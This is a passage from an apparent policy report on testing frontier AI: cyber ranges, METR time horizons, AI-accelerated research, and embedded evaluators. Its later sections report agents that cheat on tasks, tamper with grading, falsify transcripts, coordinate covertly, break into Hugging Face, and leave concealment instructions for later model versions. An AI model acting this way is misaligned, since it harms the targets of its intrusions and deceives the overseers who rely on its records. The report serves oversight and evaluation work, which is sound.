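These decisions rested on OpenAI's evidence. The Zero Energy results support the rating but could not have caused it, because AISI published them three months later. Zero Energy comes close to OpenAI's second condition, since AISI gave the models a goal but no planted route. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the results supported the Critical rating for both models. Irregular's findings fit the rating less well, because it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The sources may disagree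 about Astra, or they may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's conditions leave the company to judge what counts as "hardened" and "many".

Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, just before the mid-November launch. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical and did not comment on AISI's results, so there is no public sign that the results changed the release.

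Mythos Preview is also a weak example of government influence. AISI tested it before deployment, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers. AISI does not claim to have influenced that decision. A few weeks later, AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had made its model generally available, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out. The two decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI may have trusted its safeguards to make a wider release safe, but the range results did not determine either one.

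The clearest use of AISI's results is in advice to organisations that attackers might target. The NCSC cited Zero Energy when it told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. Haigh thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by four to six months in AISI's tests, so he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Limits on access to Astra therefore give defenders only months to prepare.

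Haigh accepts that the advice is familiar and only the urgency is new. A test that shows this urgency is still useful, since an organisation with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first. But nobody has to follow the advice, and AISI cannot require a company to delay or restrict a model.

### American plans for testing

The United States has a voluntary testing system on paper. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a way to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber-defence agency were to create a classified test of hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to covered models for up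 to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, gives 1 August as the deadline for this framework.

Developers cannot train on the questions in a classified test, because they have never seen them. But outsiders can't check whether the test is good or whether the threshold is sensible. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will never count as covered, and few people will know.

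The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days of access instead of 30.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make the tests compulsory. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally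 release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. The bill would also give a government test a direct effect on release, which AISI's tests don't have. But it would delay models, including some that turn out to be harmless. Errors in the test would also matter more than they do now, because a mistake like the one in Zero Energy's router could hold a model back for weeks.

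Thirty days should be enough to test a model on an existing range, since AISI completed its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it isn't enough to build a new range. If the NSA's existing tests were so easy that they couldn't distinguish new models, it would need a harder range, and Zero Energy took five months to build. The bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline.

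## METR's time horizon as a measure of the pace of AI

As AISI found with Zero Energy, a test can be too easy for the newest models by the time it is ready. Anyone planning a test or a law therefore needs to know how fast models are improving as well as what they can do today. The best-known estimate comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls that length the model's time horizon.

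### How METR calculates a horizon

METR staff introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and have since enlarged the set of tasks. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
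2. It runs the model six times on each task, and software scores the attempts.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the professionals have about five years' experience on average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates from experts or times from quality checks.

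If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the model's chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80 per cent horizon, set *p* to 0.8. The exponent then has to satisfy β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which gives

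80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β)

If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its 80 per cent horizon is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter. That is a factor of about 5, which gives just over 64 minutes. With a flatter slope of 0.4, the 80 per cent horizon would be only 29 minutes. Real curves can be that flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

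The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. Success rates vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

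### The series since GPT-4

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. Most are taken from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes directly from METR. That figure and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 use the original set of tasks, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Release or estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
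|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Upper end above 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
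| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No robust estimate | 13 to 11,400 hours by one method |

The long-run growth is much larger than the errors. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, it would be 75 times GPT-4's. But the measure is poor at ranking models released a few months apart. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this jump was real or a statistical artefact, but many readers took it as evidence that progress was speeding up.

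The series also has gaps, because METR chooses which models to test. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. As of August 2026, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In the January 2026 release of its larger task set, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024 and every 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A horizon that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) each year, so these estimates imply annual growth by factors of about 17 and 3.6.

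The choice of doubling time shifts the forecast for when models reach a horizon of one working month by about a year. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours. Models would reach it in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in early 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. The starting point adds as much uncertainty, because the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate spans 3.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

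Forecasters might use only recent models because developers have changed how they build them. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, and trends from earlier models may not predict later progress well. Forecasters might instead use the whole series because a short period contains few models, including those with the least certain horizons. METR also found that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks, and it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the original series. A forecaster who reports one date without showing both rates hides most of the uncertainty.

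Both rates assume exponential growth. METR compared an exponential curve with linear and hyperbolic ones, using AI models released up to March 2025, and found that the exponential fit much better. It rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. This is a fair reason not to fit one, but a logistic curve also looks exponential early on, so the data can't rule out a later slowdown.

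### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails a good share of the longer tasks. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's data. With so few tasks, and with their topics published, a developer could substantially raise its model's score by training on a few kinds of problem, even unintentionally. The larger set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has timed humans on just five of those. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated.

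If a model completes 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks and its curve has a slope of 0.6, the curve crosses 50 per cent at about 26 hours. If it completes 70 per cent, the crossing moves to about 43 hours. Among 31 long tasks, ten percentage points is about three tasks, so a few lucky runs or faulty tasks could add about 17 hours to the horizon. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

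Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day rate. That is small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6, but METR had calculated the 89-day figure before it found the mistake.

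METR produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and does not consider any of them robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software (METR, 2026). Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. According to R&D World, leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

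The 11.3-hour figure is still informative, since it describes work the model completed within the rules. But counting every cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete those tasks honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it did not do. An employer deciding whether to trust the model might care more about how often it cheats than about any of the time horizon estimates.

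METR has looked for measures without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that humans spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. A score in dollars has no fixed maximum, but these results come from one contest and a very uncertain estimate of human costs.

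The problem remains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. They add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Test tasks and real work

Critics have objected to the tasks since the measure appeared. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they are too artificial to show whether AI could replace workers. Software must be able to score them, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR had already listed these differences from real work. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality instead of by an automatic test. It therefore denies that a model with an eight-hour horizon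 can do a professional's daily work.

Witkin also considers the sample of humans small and biased. In a reply under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explains that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires start without the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, since the people who gave up might have taken longest. If the times were wrong by the same factor for every task, each horizon would change but the doubling time would not. The doubling time would be affected only if the error grew or shrank with task length, which is plausible because background knowledge probably saves more time on a long project than on a short one.

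The tasks are also nearly all about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the same pattern appears in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The trend may therefore carry over to other fields, but a 12-hour horizon for software does not indicate how long a legal or medical task the same model could complete.

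Another complaint is that success half the time is a low standard. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the models' main weakness is reliability, which a 50 per cent horizon largely ignores. He adds that METR's tasks are still hard enough to test models at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right about 80 per cent, since Mythos Preview's horizon at that level was about 4 hours, well within the tasks' range. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates. It says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

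Data from inside AI companies is a better test of whether the horizon describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with reports by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimates 80 per cent horizons on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that some, but not all, of the gap was predictable, because someone familiar with the project might complete METR's tasks in a tenth of the measured time. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October.

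A second reading is possible from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives the success rates of the company's coding agents on internal research tasks in two length bands. The last two rows of the table below come from drawing METR's curve through each month's two success rates, treating every task in a band as if it were of the band's middle length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
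| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The agents became much more likely to complete a long task but not much more dependable on short ones. The 80 per cent figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two bands. But if the pattern is real, METR's finding that the two horizons grow together does not hold for OpenAI's internal work, and both sides can find support in the same data. A researcher who can easily check a result benefits from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs much higher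 reliability.

### Who uses the horizon

The chart mostly influences forecasts and public argument. Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read *AI 2027* scenario, has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for higher scores. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the paper's main authors defended the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

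Governments have also received the measure as background evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support. They reported that the longest tasks models could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. A minister could reasonably conclude from this that rules need frequent review, but not which rules to adopt.

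The laws in the EU, California and New York set their thresholds in training compute. None of them bases a duty on a time horizon, and such a law would be hard to write given the errors near the ceiling. If a law had applied to models with time horizons above 24 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to a formal use of the time horizon. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because its horizon was on trend and almost certainly below 350 minutes. METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design or training in ways that affected risk. The horizon estimate had a wide uncertainty interval, but it could still support the judgment if a dangerous model would need a horizon of days or weeks. As horizons approach that level, the same judgment needs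 a more precise measure, but METR's has become less precise.

### Company measures of AI research

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Progress could accelerate quickly if AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs of it.

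OpenAI's report covers real tasks, which is its main advantage over METR's chart. It also shows that success varies widely with the type of work. In October, agents working alone succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved coding the systems that run finished models. But OpenAI itself estimated how long the tasks would take a human and whether the agents had succeeded, and it does not tie any action to the results.

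Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules on dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

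To measure progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is the index's recent growth rate divided by its earlier one. Published estimates have risen with each new set of models:

- Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 gave at least 1.5, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.
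- Its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.
- METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, calculated 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from the index alone whether Anthropic has met the first condition. The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline, as METR's doubling times do. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the ratio is 1.9, but it falls to 1.6 if 10 was unusually slow and the right comparison is 12. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

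The second condition is even harder to measure. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If it is right, AI explains 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

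Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. By early November, it warned in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The disagreement matters because, if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the promised security and monitoring should already be in place.

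Anthropic's test is much more closely tied to action than METR's chart, but Anthropic also has more control over the result. It calculates the index, decides which results to publish, and would bear the burden of the extra precautions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

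## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic let METR examine internal data, so METR could make its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Most outside assessors have had much less access, often a few days with a nearly finished model before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate the attack from its offices, and in November it agreed to bring in assessors from four organisations for longer periods.

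### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an AI agent a known software flaw to turn into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target system. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation.

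On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack back to ExploitGym tasks that the designers had unintentionally made impossible, because the flaws in them could not be exploited. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could install software through a package store that many agents shared, and some noticed traces of other agents' downloads there. On 8 July one agent began leaving messages in the store by creating folders with meaningful names. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

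Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. Instead, they spent days trying to replace the target programs, alter their own transcripts and tamper with the grading. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

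The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. It began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking. Removing the impossible tasks would have, but the agents would have been just as willing to attack another company when they next got stuck.

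### What three people could check in six days

The investigators first had two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also could not question the unreleased model, the main one involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers had no access either.

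Later visits produced much better evidence. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find attackers but showed little of what the other agents were doing. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

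This is an easy way to test whether a company has handed over everything relevant. If the missing agents had written a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no author in the data. But the test depends on the list of messages, which also came from OpenAI. The investigators think it unlikely that agents edited the board before OpenAI copied it, but can't rule it out, because agents later gained administrator access to the system that held it.

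The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch their AI assistants lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

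The attacking agents had learned to falsify the transcripts by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one such fake, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. An assessor who relies on a model's records now has to consider whether the model could have changed them.

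OpenAI set limits on what the investigators could examine and publish. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted independent investigations to cover the role of training, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the misconduct. METR acknowledged that an investigation of that scope could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation gives a detailed account of what the agents did but much less help in preventing a repeat.

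OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which Wijk and colleagues value at about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to be gentle with it, even when they are unpaid.

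### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with access he described as "employee-like". The evaluators would stay for weeks or months and could follow a model through its training and its use by the company's own staff.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of external testing. In early 2026, several companies went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed each company as a whole, and METR planned to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new releases. The companies approved which private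 facts METR could publish.

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether models deceive their developers, made the case for placing assessors inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and an outsider can't learn this by questioning the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face attack strongly supports the first point, since it involved an unreleased model and a test of the finished product would have come too late. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument does not depend on who does the work.

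The pledges then became part of a political agreement in late September, when President Trump presented a voluntary accord to the leaders of the main American AI companies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord did not settle important details, including how much access the auditor or evaluator would have, who would pay them and to whom they would report, so a company could comply by hiring almost any auditor for almost any task.

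Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. It acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

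Choosing Accenture creates a conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be harder to intimidate than a small non-profit because it is large enough to survive losing one client. But a critical report could damage a partnership it wants to grow. Anthropic's arrangement would have trouble meeting an independence rule like the one in New York City's hiring law.

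### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its own assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of them a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Code, datasets, training records, checkpoints and authorised staff | The public, in two reports |
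| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | The public, for released models; a board committee, for everything |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

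A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. With checkpoints from different moments, an assessor can see when a bad behavior appeared and look for the rewards that encouraged it. The Hugging Face investigation lacked this kind of evidence. METR also plans to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

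Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, the largest such team with a published size. Outside assessors have often had only a few days. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a more complete assessment to follow in 2027.

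OpenAI decides what each assessor may see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This is a useful safeguard because readers can then tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and found none, or was not allowed to look.

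**Contact with staff.** Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

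**Redaction and publication.** OpenAI sees the reports first and can ask for cuts to protect confidential information. Apollo and Transluce may both explain how the cuts affected their conclusions. OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in September as one of the company's principles for outside assessment. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but less so when it finds that a company's tests are poor.

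Transluce has also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce had found signs of trouble in that model beforehand, it could have told OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public or Hugging Face. The committee receives Transluce's full findings and can hear complaints about OpenAI's conduct, so someone other than the company's managers will see them, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

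**Payment and conflicts of interest.** Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments either, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free use of their models. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs such checks, but it could also use them to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

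Goodfire fits the label of independent assessor least well. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a different service from telling the public whether they are safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

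### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is the easiest to judge because it consists of four claims that could turn out to be false:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

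Apollo will assess these claims in two stages and publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. It uses "subversion" to mean a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of later models.

For the first claim, Apollo can look through training records for cases where a model earned a reward by hiding something or evading a check. UA.News notes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to conceal errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Assessors who had only the finished model might never have seen those instructions, but with the training records they can look for them and check what the model was being rewarded for at the time.

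The second claim has the weakness of any clean test result, since Apollo may simply not find the situation that would set the model off. The third avoids this problem by using records of real work, but rare events are hard to rule out. Suppose Apollo reads *n* randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If a share *r* of all records contained an attempt, the probability of finding none would be

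(1 − r)^n

With 10,000 records, this probability falls below 5 per cent once *r* exceeds about 0.0003. Apollo could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 records in 10,000 contained an attempt. But if OpenAI's staff had used the model in a million sessions, there could still have been about 300 attempts. Apollo could do better by concentrating on records flagged as suspicious instead of a random sample, but it would then depend on the system that flagged them.

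The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt, which makes the fourth claim the most important. Assessors find subversion largely by reading what a model writes while it reasons. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, finding no incriminating records is weak evidence for the second and third claims as well. Apollo might test the fourth claim by giving a model a task that requires covert planning and checking whether the plan appears in its written reasoning.

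The four claims give Apollo a more manageable task than a general request to check whether OpenAI is safe, and they let readers notice if Apollo answers only part of the question. They do not specify what OpenAI must do if one of them proves false, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether to take steps such as changing its training or stopping internal use of the model.

### Whether this is employee-like access

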